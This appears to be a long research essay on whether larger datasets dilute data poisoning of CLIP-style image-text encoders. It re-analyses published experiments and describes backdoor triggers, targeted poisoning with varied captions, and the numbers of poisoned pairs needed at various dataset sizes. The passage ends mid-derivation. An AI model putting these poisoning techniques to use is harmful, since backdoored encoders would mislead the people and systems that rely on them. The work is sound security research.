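# Does Scale Dilute or Amplify the Poisoning of Contrastive Image-Text Encoders?

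## How contrastive encoders are poisoned, and two ways to count the poison

Contrastive image-text encoders are neural networks that map images and text to vectors in a shared space, placing an image close to text that describes it and far from text that does not. The best known is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. *MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists image classification, image search and serving as the vision component of multimodal language models among the uses of such encoders.

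Web crawlers collect the training images and their accompanying text, often the alt-text that a browser shows when an image fails to load, and the pairs usually go into training without human review. Anyone who can post images online can therefore try to poison the dataset by adding false pairs. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) was the first study of data poisoning in contrastive image-text encoders, and one of its attacks succeeded with 300 false pairs among 3 million. The largest image-text datasets are now thousands of times bigger. An attacker today might need thousands of times more false pairs, still about 300, or even fewer.

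### How CLIP learns and classifies

CLIP has two networks, an image encoder *f* that maps an image *x* to a vector and a text encoder *g* that maps a text *t* to a vector of the same dimension. CLIP scales both vectors to length 1, so their inner product equals the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

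Training proceeds in batches. In a batch of *B* pairs there are *B*² ways to combine an image with a text, of which *B* are the real pairs and *B*² − *B* are wrong. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, who introduced CLIP, used batches of 32,768 pairs, which makes more than a billion combinations at every step. Write $s_{ij} = \langle f(x_i), g(t_j)\rangle$ for the similarity between image *i* and text *j*. The loss, which is the quantity that training lowers, has an image half and a text half:

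$$L_I = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}, \qquad L_T = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}\exp(s_{ji}/\tau)}, \qquad L = \frac{L_I + L_T}{2}$$

*VeCLIP* (2023) gives the same formula with sums in place of the averages. In the image half, the fraction is the probability $p_{ii}$ that the model assigns to the right text for image *i* among the *B* texts in the batch. The temperature τ, which CLIP learns along with its other parameters, controls how much a small difference in similarity changes that probability.

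The logarithm splits each summand into two terms, $-s_{ii}/\tau$ and $\log\sum_j \exp(s_{ij}/\tau)$. Training lowers the first by pulling image *i* and its own text together, which raises their similarity. It lowers the second by reducing the similarity between image *i* and the texts in the batch, which pushes the image away from the other *B* − 1 texts. Differentiating shows that the net pull on the real pair is proportional to $(1 - p_{ii})/\tau$ and the push against a wrong text *j* is proportional to $p_{ij}/\tau$. The push is therefore strongest against the wrong texts that are already nearest, and the pull fades once the model has learned the pair. The text half of the loss likewise pulls text *i* toward its own image and pushes it away from the other images.

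The formula has no term for whether a text is true of its image. A false pair therefore pulls on the vectors in the same way as a true one, and often more strongly at first, because its $p_{ii}$ starts low. The formula also doesn't include the size of the whole dataset, *N*. Within one batch, a false pair competes with *B* − 1 others whether the dataset holds a million pairs or ten billion. If a larger dataset dilutes poison, it must do so over the course of training, through the other pairs that move the same vectors between appearances of the false pair.

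After training, a user can sort images into classes for which the model never received labels. This is zero-shot classification. The user writes a short description $t_c$ of each class *c*, such as "A photo of a dog", and the text encoder turns the descriptions into vectors. The predicted class for an image is the one whose description lies nearest:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_c\, \langle f(x), g(t_c)\rangle$$

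Radford and colleagues averaged the vectors of 80 phrasings for each of the 1,000 classes in the ImageNet benchmark. Their best model reached 76.2% accuracy without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images. An attacker who can move an image's vector close to the descriptions of a wrong class can exploit the same procedure to make the model assign the image to that class.

### Targeted poisoning and backdoors

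A poisoned pair is an image-text pair that an attacker adds to the training data to change the model's behaviour. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to classify one chosen image as one chosen wrong class. For example, to make the model classify a particular photograph of a dog as "basketball", the attacker adds pairs that join that photograph to captions about basketball. If the attack works, zero-shot classification returns "basketball" for that photograph and still returns "dog" for other photographs of dogs.

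A backdoor affects more inputs, because it makes the model classify any image that carries a chosen pattern, the trigger, as the attacker's class. The attacker puts the same small checkerboard patch on many different photographs and gives them all basketball captions. The patch is the one visual feature they share, so the encoder learns to place images with the patch near basketball texts. A photograph of a cat with the patch on it is then classified as "basketball". Carlini and Terzis used a patch of 16 × 16 pixels on images of 224 × 224, about half a percent of the area.

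In both examples, the attacker controls only some of the data. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025) uses the same two definitions and limit on the attacker, and contrasts this limit with studies in which the attacker also manipulates training. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) adds that a backdoor has to keep accuracy on ordinary images high, since a visible drop would reveal the attack.

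In contrastive training, unlike ordinary classification, the model can lower the loss on a false pair by moving the image's vector toward the text's or the text's vector toward the image's. Only the first helps an attack on the image encoder. Carlini and Terzis therefore paired the target image with a varied set of captions, reasoning that the model could move one image more easily than every caption. Ten different captions on one image constrain the model differently from one caption repeated ten times, which is one reason to count *distinct* poisoned pairs.

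### Measuring whether an attack worked

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the poisoned model gives the attacker's chosen output. Carlini and Terzis estimated it for targeted poisoning by training 32 models and taking the fraction that misclassified the target image. They could plant several targeted attacks in the same model but only one backdoor, so they had to train 32 new models for each backdoor setting. Testing three poison levels took about 10,000 GPU hours.

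For their further experiments they turned to a cheaper measure with less noise, the backdoor z-score. It compares how similar the vectors of random images are to each other with and without the trigger:

$$z = \frac{\text{mean similarity with trigger} - \text{mean similarity without trigger}}{\text{standard deviation of similarity without trigger}}$$

The published definition divides by the variance, but Carlini and Terzis interpret the result in standard deviations. They describe the gap between a mean similarity of 0.78 with the trigger and 0.1 without it as five standard deviations, whereas dividing by the variance would give roughly 37. The formula above follows their interpretation and divides by the standard deviation.

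A high z-score means that images with the trigger have clustered together, but not necessarily around the attacker's class. Carlini and Terzis defend using it in place of the success rate because they found that the chance of two images getting the same label rose exponentially with the similarity of their vectors. This makes the z-score a reasonable but indirect substitute. They report z-scores in their experiments on scale, so those results call for some care.

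### Count, rate and the scaling exponent

Papers commonly state the amount of poison in an attack as a count or a rate. The poison count *k* is the number of distinct poisoned pairs, and the poison rate *r* = *k*/*N* is their share of the *N* pairs in the training set. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* defines the attacker's budget as a rate, while Carlini and Terzis give both figures, 300 images and 0.01%. The two measures are interchangeable for a single dataset, but they lead to different predictions when *N* changes.

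To put the question exactly, fix a success rate, say 50%, and let *k*\* be the poison count that reaches it. Then suppose that

$$k^* = c\,N^a$$

The constant *c* absorbs whatever else makes an attack easy or hard, including its kind: on the same 3 million pairs, Carlini and Terzis got results from three poisoned pairs in targeted poisoning and from 300 in a backdoor. The scaling exponent *a* carries the effect of dataset size. The matching rate is *r*\* = *cN*^(*a*−1), so the count and the rate can move in opposite directions. Take an attack that needs 300 pairs among 3 million and ask what it needs among 5 billion, a dataset about 1,667 times as large:

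- If *a* = 0, the count is constant. The attacker still needs 300 pairs, now 0.000006% of the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports this pattern for language models.
- If *a* = 1, the rate is constant. The attacker needs 0.01% again, which is 500,000 pairs.
- If *a* lies between 0 and 1, clean data dilutes the poison partially. With *a* = 0.5 the attacker needs about 12,000 pairs: more than before, but a much smaller share.
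- If *a* is below 0, scale amplifies the poison. With *a* = −0.1 about 140 pairs would do.

A defender who assumes that poisoning requires a fixed fraction of the dataset will consider a 5-billion-pair dataset safe from anyone who cannot place half a million false pairs. If poisoning instead requires a fixed number of pairs, regardless of dataset size, an attacker needs less than a thousandth as many.

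*ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) held the poison rate fixed in one test while the dataset grew, so *k* rose in proportion to *N*. Attack success climbed quickly once there were enough poisoned samples, then levelled off. Under a constant-rate law, success would have stayed flat, so the climb points to an exponent below 1, but it is consistent with both *a* = 0 and *a* = 0.5. To distinguish them, an experimenter has to hold *k* fixed while *N* grows, or find *k*\* at several dataset sizes. Even then, the power law is an assumption, and the exponent may differ between small and large datasets, or between targeted poisoning and backdoors.

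The formula holds encoder size fixed. A larger encoder might need more or less poison at the same *N*, which would change *c*. Outside controlled experiments, encoders and datasets tend to grow together. Chuang and colleagues, for instance, found that an encoder of the largest size OpenAI had released lacked the capacity for their worldwide dataset, but that the next size up had enough. Comparing an old, small model trained on little data with a new, large one trained on much more would mix the effects of encoder size and dataset size, and could suggest amplification even if the extra data diluted the poison.

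### How large the datasets are

Here, *N* is the number of distinct pairs. Papers on training often report pairs *seen*, which counts repeats. CLIP, for example, was trained on 400 million pairs for 32 epochs, which makes 12.8 billion pairs seen. For each of the main datasets, the table shows 300 poisoned pairs as a share of the dataset and a poisoning rate of 0.01% as a number of pairs.

| Dataset | Distinct pairs | 300 poisoned pairs as a share | 0.01% as a count |
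|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 3 million | 1 in 10,000 | 300 |
| YFCC subset | 15 million | 1 in 50,000 | 1,500 |
| CLIP's training set | 400 million | 1 in 1.3 million | 40,000 |
| LAION-5B | 5.85 billion | 1 in 19.5 million | 585,000 |
| WebLI | 10 billion | 1 in 33 million | 1 million |
| CommonPool | 12.8 billion | 1 in 43 million | 1.28 million |
| WebLI-100B | 100 billion | 1 in 333 million | 10 million |

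Radford and colleagues made the YFCC subset by taking a collection of 100 million Flickr photographs and removing those without an English title or description. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, released the first openly available dataset with billions of pairs, 2.32 billion of them in English. CommonPool, from *DataComp* (2023), is raw data from which researchers select training sets. WebLI belongs to Google, and *SigLIP 2* (2025) gives its size as 10 billion images with 12 billion alt-texts. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, built the hundred-billion version of WebLI to test the effect of another tenfold increase. At Meta, Mishra, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Xray-Visual Models*, trained on pairs from Facebook and Instagram. They give the number as more than 15 billion in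 their summary but about 10 billion in their description of the final dataset.

Google's encoders in this list also differ from CLIP in their loss, replacing the fractions above with the sigmoid loss of *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023). Carlini and Terzis attacked models trained with CLIP's loss, so applying their results to WebLI means extrapolating to a different loss as well as a different dataset size.

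Carlini and Terzis used the two smallest datasets in the table, so a small exponent is hard to detect. From 3 million to 15 million pairs, an exponent of 0.2 would raise the required count from 300 to about 410, a difference that a noisy experiment could easily miss. From 3 million to 10 billion, the same exponent would raise it to about 1,500, and an exponent of 1 would raise it to a million.

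## What happens when the training set grows and the poison does not

In a backdoor experiment, Carlini and Terzis fixed the number of poisoned pairs and varied the amount of clean data. Training on larger datasets would have cost too much, so they instead cut Conceptual Captions from 3 million pairs to as few as 50,000. This is a sixtyfold range, compared with the fivefold step from Conceptual Captions to YFCC.

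### Backdoors among 50,000 to 3 million pairs

Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP with a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, as its image encoder. Each model trained for 30 epochs, or passes through the training set, in batches of 1,024 pairs. Each training set contained either 75 or 300 poisoned pairs, with the trigger patch always in the upper left corner of the image. They trained eight models for each point on the curve and measured the backdoor z-score, which shows how tightly images with the trigger cluster together.

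With 300 poisoned pairs, the z-score stayed almost constant from 50,000 training pairs to 3 million. With 75, it stayed steady up to 1 million and then fell at 2 million and 3 million, the only statistically significant change in the experiment. The backdoor was still present at 3 million, with a z-score of 2.5, about half the value for 300 poisoned pairs. The table also lists the poison rates.

| Training pairs | Rate with 75 poisoned | Result | Rate with 300 poisoned | Result |
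|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.15% | full strength | 0.6% | full strength |
| 1 million | 0.0075% | full strength | 0.03% | full strength |
| 2 million | 0.00375% | weaker | 0.015% | full strength |
| 3 million | 0.0025% | weaker | 0.01% | full strength |

Carlini and Terzis concluded that there seems to be a threshold of "enough" poisoned pairs, beyond which the dataset can grow without weakening the attack. If that threshold is a count, it lies between 75 and 300. But the table fits a threshold on the poisoned fraction of the dataset at least as well, because every setting at or above 0.0075% kept its full strength and every setting at or below 0.00375% lost some. Readers can easily take the paper's closing claim, that scaling up the dataset does not prevent the attack from succeeding, to mean that 300 pairs would also be enough among 400 million, but the table does not establish this.

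### Why the experiment cannot separate count from rate

Let *k*\*(*N*) be the smallest poison count that gives a full-strength backdoor among *N* training pairs. The experiment then places three limits on it:

$$k^*(1\text{M}) \le 75, \qquad k^*(2\text{M}) > 75, \qquad k^*(3\text{M}) \le 300$$

The required poison count can't be strictly constant, because it was at most 75 at 1 million pairs and more than 75 at 2 million. It could still have risen between those two sizes and then levelled off somewhere below 300, which is roughly what "enough" implies, but nothing in the experiment shows the levelling off.

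A constant rate satisfies all three limits without any such addition. If *k*\* = *rN*, the limits require *r* to be more than 0.00375% and at most 0.0075%. 300 poisoned pairs are then enough for a dataset of up to 4 to 8 million pairs, depending on *r*. A constant-rate law therefore predicts that the 300-pair curve is flat up to 3 million pairs and starts to fall a little later. The experiment stopped just before the dataset size at which the two explanations would predict different results.

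Other exponents fit too. Under the power law *k*\* = *cN*^*a*, the 75-pair attack reaches its limit between 1 and 2 million pairs, and the 300-pair attack at 3 million or later. These limits allow any positive exponent up to ln 4 / ln 1.5, or about 3.4. The experiment gives some evidence against an exponent of exactly zero over this range, but it can't distinguish 0.1 from 1.

The choice of rule matters little at 3 million pairs but a great deal at the sizes companies use. The next table extends three of the possible rules from the point where the 75-pair attack weakened.

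| Rule | Needed at 3 million | Needed at 400 million | Needed at 5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count levels off | 75 to 300 | 75 to 300 | 75 to 300 |
| Exponent of 0.5 | 90 to 130 | 1,100 to 1,500 | 3,800 to 5,300 |
| Constant rate | 110 to 225 | 15,000 to 30,000 | 190,000 to 375,000 |

The ranges overlap at 3 million pairs, but at 5 billion the constant-rate prediction is at least 600 times the constant-count one. Both predictions at 5 billion are extrapolated from an experiment more than a thousand times smaller, so the numbers in the last column are not forecasts and only indicate how much depends on which assumption is right.

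One reason to put less weight on the flat 300-pair curve is that the z-score had reached a ceiling. With training sets of up to 1 million pairs, 75 and 300 poisoned pairs produced the same score, which Carlini and Terzis attribute to the fixed position of the patch. If quadrupling the poison doesn't raise the score, cutting the poisoning rate to a quarter may not lower it, so the curve could stay flat even as clean data dilutes the poison.

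The z-score also measures success only indirectly. With 300 poisoned pairs among 3 million, it was about five, yet the attack on zero-shot classification succeeded only 50% of the time. The success rate may have been higher on the smaller training sets, and a z-score near its ceiling would not necessarily show the difference.

Training length grew with the dataset. Thirty epochs take about 1,500 model updates on 50,000 pairs and about 88,000 on 3 million, so the encoders trained on the smallest datasets must have learned far less about images in general. Each poisoned pair appeared 30 times regardless of dataset size, so the number of exposures doesn't explain why the 75-pair attack weakened. But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more data from the effect of longer training.

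### Targeted poisoning on two datasets

For targeted poisoning, Carlini and Terzis trained models on either Conceptual Captions, which has 3 million pairs, or a 15-million-pair subset of YFCC. They chose the target images and wrong classes at random. Three poisoned pairs among 3 million made the model give the attacker's class 40% of the time, while 15 among 15 million succeeded 20% of the time.

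The blog post *How Do We Attack a Contrastive Model?* (2021) gives a higher figure for the first of these results, 60% success with two pairs. That figure comes from an earlier version of the paper, which counted an attack as successful if the attacker's class was among the model's top five predictions. For the 40% figure, an attack succeeded only if the attacker's class came first.

Both attacks poisoned one pair in a million, but the attack on the larger dataset, YFCC, succeeded half as often. If success depended only on the poisoning rate, the two attacks would have done equally well. If it depended only on the number of poisoned pairs, the YFCC attack would have done better, because it used five times as many. Three pairs were enough to reach 40% on the smaller dataset, and fifteen were too few to do so on the larger one. Taken at face value, these figures imply an exponent above 1, meaning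 that the number of poisoned pairs needed grows faster than the dataset.

The figures are noisy, though. If each of them rests on 32 independent outcomes, one per trained model, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{32} + \frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{32}} \approx 0.11$$

The gap of 0.20 is about 1.8 standard errors. If the true success rates were equal, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur about 7% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with a constant rate and too weak to show that the exponent is above 1.

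This result is harder to reconcile with a constant count, which calls for comparing fifteen pairs on each dataset. More poison should not make an attack less successful, so fifteen pairs among 3 million should succeed at least as often as three did, and the expected gap is at least 1.8 standard errors. If they succeeded 60% of the time, for example, the gap would be 3.6 standard errors. Carlini and Terzis describe YFCC as not much harder to poison despite being five times as large, which is fair if they mean that a handful of pairs still has some effect. But fifteen pairs on YFCC succeeded half as often as three did on the smaller dataset, and that is evidence of dilution if it is evidence of anything about size.

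A difference in results between Conceptual Captions and YFCC may not be due to size, because YFCC's captions, written by Flickr users, are also noisier. *ToxicTextCLIP* offers a way to separate content from size, because it trained on 1 million pairs from each dataset. Without any attack, the model trained on Conceptual Captions classified 33% of test images correctly, compared with 11% for the model trained on YFCC. The test images came from Conceptual Captions, which favours the first model, but the gap is large.

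Backdoors were harder to plant in the YFCC sample than in Conceptual Captions, although the two datasets were the same size. *ToxicTextCLIP* put triggers in the captions and tested whether a caption with the trigger would retrieve images of the attacker's class. On Conceptual Captions, 50 to 75 poisoned pairs brought such images into the top five results more than 80% of the time. On YFCC, reaching the same level took 75 pairs with a single-word trigger and 250 with a sentence, more than three times as many as the sentence trigger needed on Conceptual Captions. The paper suggests that noise makes it harder for the model to form the false association.

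Targeted poisoning, the kind used in the comparison between 3 and 15 million pairs, looks different. *ToxicTextCLIP* attacked 24 images with 35 poisoned captions each, and its success rates work out to 23 images on Conceptual Captions and 22 on YFCC. An older, simpler method succeeded on 15 and 16, respectively. These results show no sign that YFCC's content makes targeted poisoning harder. They only somewhat weaken the case that noise caused the drop from 40% to 20%, because 35 poisoned pairs per image among 1 million is 35 times the rate that Carlini and Terzis used, and noise may matter more when the attack is weaker.

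### Later tests of dataset size

Two later papers changed the dataset size while holding the poison rate fixed, and they got different results.

In *ToxicTextCLIP*, success rose quickly and then levelled off as the training set grew, on both Conceptual Captions and YFCC. The paper presents this as support for the idea that the quantity of poison drives success. The rise does suggest that the poisoning rate alone doesn't determine success, but training length again complicates the result. The standard setup was ten epochs with batches of 512, so a smaller training set means fewer updates as well as fewer poisoned pairs. On 1 million pairs, targeted poisoning needed two epochs, or about 3,900 updates, to reach 50% success. A model trained on a tenth of the data would receive only about 2,000 updates in all ten epochs. Some of the rise could therefore come from undertraining on the small datasets.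 The plateau is weak evidence about larger datasets, because once an attack nearly always works, adding more poison can't improve it much.

The other test suggests that an attack needs a constant poisoning rate as the dataset grows. Yang, He and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, tried to make descriptions of boats retrieve pictures of dogs. They used COCO, a dataset of photographs with several captions each, and poisoned 1,420 image-text pairs, about 0.24% of the total. They then repeated the attack at the same rate on half and on a quarter of the data, or roughly 710 and 355 poisoned pairs. The attack's performance showed no correlation with dataset size.

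If only the count mattered, the attack on the quarter-sized dataset should have been weaker, since it had a quarter of the poison. A ceiling doesn't easily explain the result either, because on the full dataset the attack brought a target image into the top ten for only 52% of the boat descriptions. Yang and colleagues also found that raising the poison rate on a dataset of fixed size made the attack stronger. More poison therefore helped when the clean data stayed the same but not when it grew in proportion, as one would expect if the exponent were 1.

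However, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's finished CLIP model, continuing its training on the smaller dataset for ten epochs with batches of 128, rather than training an encoder from scratch. The model could already recognize boats and dogs. The clean COCO pairs reinforced what it had learned from 400 million other pairs, so they may have opposed the poison differently from clean data during pretraining, when the encoder starts untrained. The experiment also covered only three dataset sizes over a fourfold range. I consider this modest evidence about fine-tuning and very weak evidence about pretraining.

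Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023), in *CleanCLIP*, came closest to repeating the 2021 experiment. Their paper is mainly about a defence, but it also reports how well the attacks worked before the defence. They trained models from scratch on three datasets, each containing 1,500 poisoned pairs. The backdoor succeeded 99.73% of the time with 500,000 training pairs, 98.85% with 1.5 million and 99.94% with 3 million.

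This looks like strong support for a constant count until one compares it with their other results on the full 3 million pairs:

| Poisoned pairs among 3 million | Poison rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.0025% | 95.26% |
| 300 | 0.01% | 98.1% |
| 1,500 | 0.05% | 99.94% |

If 75 pairs were nearly enough for complete success, 1,500 was about twenty times what the attack needed. If the attack needs a constant 0.0025% of the dataset, 1,500 pairs would keep working until the dataset reached 60 million pairs. A test that uses 1,500 poisoned pairs and ends at 3 million therefore can't detect dilution.

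### Why 75 pairs were enough in one experiment and too few in another

Bansal and colleagues' 95.26% success rate is surprising because it is nearly twice the 50% that Carlini and Terzis measured in 2021 with four times as much poison (300 pairs). The two experiments used the same dataset, the same type of image encoder and similar patches.

Bansal and colleagues trained for 64 epochs instead of 30, so each poisoned pair appeared about twice as many times. They also used batches of 128 pairs instead of 1,024. Together these changes raised the number of updates from about 88,000 to 1.5 million. They also used AdamW instead of SGD with momentum as the optimiser.

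The captions probably helped too. In the 2021 backdoor experiments, the false captions came from the training data and only had to mention the attacker's class. Bansal and colleagues used stock captions such as "a photo of a banana", which closely resemble the descriptions used in zero-shot classification. Training on them pulls images with the trigger almost directly toward the text later used to classify them. None of the reported experiments varies these factors one at a time, so the results don't show which mattered most.

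The comparison informs the constant *c* in the power law but does not determine the exponent. It shows that neither 300 pairs nor 0.01% is a natural threshold. With this training setup, about 75 pairs would suffice at any size if the required count is constant, while a constant rate would require up to 10,000 pairs at 400 million and up to 125,000 at 5 billion. Both predictions are lower than before, but they still differ by more than a factor of a thousand at 5 billion.

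### No controlled test above 15 million pairs

The YFCC models from 2021 still appear to have the largest training set of any contrastive encoders trained from scratch on a controlled amount of poison. A non-exhaustive literature search up to October 2026 found none trained on more than 15 million pairs. Recent work has mostly used smaller datasets. *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) used 3 million pairs because of limited computing resources and notes that many recent studies use similar amounts. *BadCLIP++* (2026) gives the same dataset as its example of a large-scale corpus.

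Some papers report backdoors in models trained on far more data, but they added the poison afterwards. Bansal and colleagues took the CLIP model that OpenAI had trained on 400 million pairs and fine-tuned it on 500,000 more, of which 1,500 were poisoned. The backdoor succeeded 94.6% of the time. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) used the same numbers of clean and poisoned pairs to backdoor two sizes of CLIP. In both cases, the poison made up 0.3% of the fine-tuning data, and fine-tuning did not revisit the original 400 million pairs, so neither result shows that 1,500 poisoned pairs can overcome 400 million clean ones.

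The compute needed for training explains much of the gap. Carlini and Terzis needed about 100 GPU-hours to train one model on Conceptual Captions and 600 on YFCC. At the same rate per pair, training one model on 400 million pairs would take roughly 13,000 to 16,000 GPU-hours on their hardware. Newer hardware reduces that time, but each point on the curve needs several models because finding *k*\* means repeating the training at different poison counts.

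A much smaller experiment could still separate the two main explanations. A researcher could add 300 poisoned pairs to the full YFCC subset and 300 to a random sample of 3 million of its pairs, keeping the 2021 training setup. Using one source for both would remove the difference in content. The poison rate in the full subset would be 0.002%, below every rate at which the original backdoor kept its strength. The backdoor should therefore be clearly weaker there if the attack needs a constant poison rate, but not if the number of poisoned pairs it needs levels off as the dataset grows. Training eight models at each size would take about 5,800 GPU-hours, a little over half of what Carlini and Terzis used to measure backdoor success rates.

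## Whether larger encoders are easier to poison

If larger encoders learn a false association from fewer examples, the constant *c* in *k*\* = *cN*^*a* falls as encoders grow, which could offset some of the dilution from extra clean pairs. Carlini and Terzis tested encoder size in a second backdoor experiment. As with dataset size, they could not afford to scale up, so they made the encoder smaller.

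### Encoders with 1, 5 and 30 million parameters

Carlini and Terzis concluded that larger models are easier to backdoor. Their attack never succeeded on an encoder with 1 million parameters. At 5 million, it worked in some training runs and failed in others, with backdoor z-scores ranging from 0.3 to 5.4. At 30 million, roughly the size of their standard model, every run scored between 5.1 and 5.9.

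The best run at 5 million parameters scored about as high as a typical run at 30 million. The backdoor formed more reliably in the larger encoder, but it wasn't clearly stronger in the runs where it formed. That looks like a threshold in encoder size, and the 30-million-parameter encoder may already be past it. The experiment can't show whether a much larger encoder, such as the roughly 300-million-parameter image encoder in OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, would be even easier to backdoor.

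Z-scores are also hard to compare across encoders. Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so if random clean images have a mean similarity of *m* with a standard deviation of *s*, the z-score can't exceed (1 − *m*)/*s*. This maximum is about 6.6 for the model in which Carlini and Terzis measured a rise of five standard deviations, so scores between 5.1 and 5.9 have little room to rise. An encoder that places all images closer together or farther apart has a different maximum, so the same score may not mean the same success rate.

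The larger encoders were also more accurate on clean images. An encoder too small to learn how ordinary captions relate to images may fail to learn the attacker's association for the same reason. To separate the effect of size from that of general learning ability, experimenters would have to compare encoders of different sizes at equal accuracy, for instance by training the small one for longer. The distinction matters for predicting how vulnerability changes when encoders grow but accuracy barely improves. A company choosing an encoder may not care about it, since the company wants the accurate model and gets the vulnerability either way.

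Carlini and Terzis never scaled the encoder and the dataset together. Suppose that the required count falls with the number of parameters *M* as well as depending on *N*:

$$k^* = c\,N^a M^{-b}$$

LAION-5B has about 1,950 times as many pairs as Conceptual Captions, while ViT-L/14's image encoder is only about ten times as large as the 2021 model. If the attack needs a constant poison rate (*a* = 1), the tenfold larger encoder would have to need 1,950 times less poison to keep the required poison count unchanged, which means *b* ≈ 3.3. With *a* = 0.5 it would have to need 44 times less, and with *a* = 0.1 about half as much. An encoder effect could plausibly cancel weak dilution, but it would have to be enormous to cancel the dilution implied by a constant poison rate. The experiment gives no estimate of *b*, because Carlini and Terzis compared z-scores and did not measure how much poison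 each encoder needs.

### Larger CLIP models poisoned during fine-tuning

Most results for larger encoders come from fine-tuning a pretrained CLIP model on poisoned data. Yang and colleagues used this method because training from scratch requires so much data and computing power.

*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* compares two sizes of vision transformer, ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14. Vision transformers are networks that cut an image into square tiles and process the tiles as a sequence. B and L stand for "base" and "large", and the numbers give the tile width in pixels. Each model trained for ten epochs on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned with captions about bananas. The table shows how often each model classified triggered images as "banana", and its accuracy on clean images before and after the attack.

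| Trigger | Attack success, ViT-B/32 | Attack success, ViT-L/14 | Clean accuracy, ViT-B/32 | Clean accuracy, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch of random noise | 84.48% | 99.93% | 63.34% → 61.69% | 75.55% → 74.89% |
| Faint noise over the whole image | 99.67% | 99.94% | 63.34% → 61.39% | 75.55% → 74.76% |
| Slight warping of the whole image | 93.12% | 99.80% | 63.34% → 61.32% | 75.55% → 74.76% |

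The larger encoder was easier to backdoor with every trigger. The gap was widest for the patch, which failed on about 16% of images with ViT-B/32 and on fewer than 0.1% with ViT-L/14. However, the table gives no spread across repeated runs, and the whole-image noise could barely improve because it already worked on almost every image with ViT-B/32.

Tile size may explain part of the gap. The trigger patch measures 16 × 16 pixels, so it can fill at most a quarter of one 32-pixel tile, but it is larger than a 14-pixel tile. ViT-L/14 could therefore detect it more easily for a reason unrelated to the number of parameters. This explanation doesn't work as well for warping, which changes the whole image and also succeeded more often on the larger encoder.

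Another comparison in the same paper suggests that the type of encoder can matter as much as its size. This time the text encoder stayed fixed, and two image encoders were trained as classifiers on data with 3% of the images poisoned: ViT-B/32 and ConvNeXt-Base, a convolutional network with about the same number of parameters. On ImageNet, the patch succeeded 93.6% of the time against ViT-B/32 and 99.9% against ConvNeXt-Base. On SUN397, a dataset of scenes, the rates were 91.4% and almost 100%. The two encoders had learned from different datasets before the attack, so architecture may not fully explain the difference either. Yang and colleagues also varied the type of image encoder, among other settings, and describe their attacks' performance as relatively stable.

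All these experiments measure how readily a finished encoder learns one more association. ViT-L/14 starts fine-tuning with better features than ViT-B/32, as its higher clean accuracy shows, and an untrained encoder would not have that advantage. The comparison between them also used a poison rate thirty times the one Carlini and Terzis used for their main backdoor result. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* assumes an attacker who has the finished model, poisons it and releases it to unsuspecting users. That attacker can easily add another thousand poisoned pairs, whereas someone posting images online has to get each pair into the dataset. I think the table is fair evidence that larger finished encoders learn backdoors more reliably, but little evidence of how many poisoned pairs a larger encoder would need during pretraining.

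### Spare capacity

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) relates backdoors to excess capacity, the capacity a model has beyond what the clean task requires. For example, suppose a linear classifier multiplies each coordinate of an image vector by a weight and adds up the results, and the last coordinate of every clean image is 0. The last weight has no effect on clean images, so training can give it any value without losing accuracy on them. If the trigger adds 1 to the last coordinate, a large enough weight there can push every triggered image into the attacker's class. If the classifier needed all its weights for clean images, a change that served the trigger would usually reduce its accuracy on them.

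The 2021 experiment fits this account. The smallest encoder may have had too little capacity to learn the backdoor, and the middle one may have had just enough to learn it in some training runs. ViT-L/14 also lost less clean accuracy in the fine-tuning experiment, 0.7 to 0.8 percentage points compared with 1.7 to 2.0 for ViT-B/32. However, fine-tuning on new captions can shift accuracy even without poison, so the trigger may not explain that difference.

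Spare capacity depends on the dataset as well as the encoder. A larger and more varied dataset gives the encoder more to learn, so scaling both together could leave spare capacity unchanged or even reduce it. For example, Chuang and colleagues found that an encoder the size of ViT-L/14 was too small for their worldwide dataset. Even a model with plenty of room has to learn the backdoor from examples, and spare capacity alone doesn't determine how many examples that takes, so it gives no value for *a*.

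### How learned features make a backdoor cheaper

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, calculate how much poison an attack needs in a problem simple enough to solve exactly. The clean data form two equally common classes, positive and negative, each with a Gaussian distribution around its own mean. The attacker takes some positive examples, moves them a distance α along a fixed direction **v** and labels them negative. The direction is the trigger and α is its strength, measured here in standard deviations of the clean data along **v**. Poisoned examples make up a share *r* of the training set.

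The model is a single quadratic neuron, which classifies an input **x** by the sign of

$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + \frac{\beta}{2}(\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{x})^2 + b_0$$

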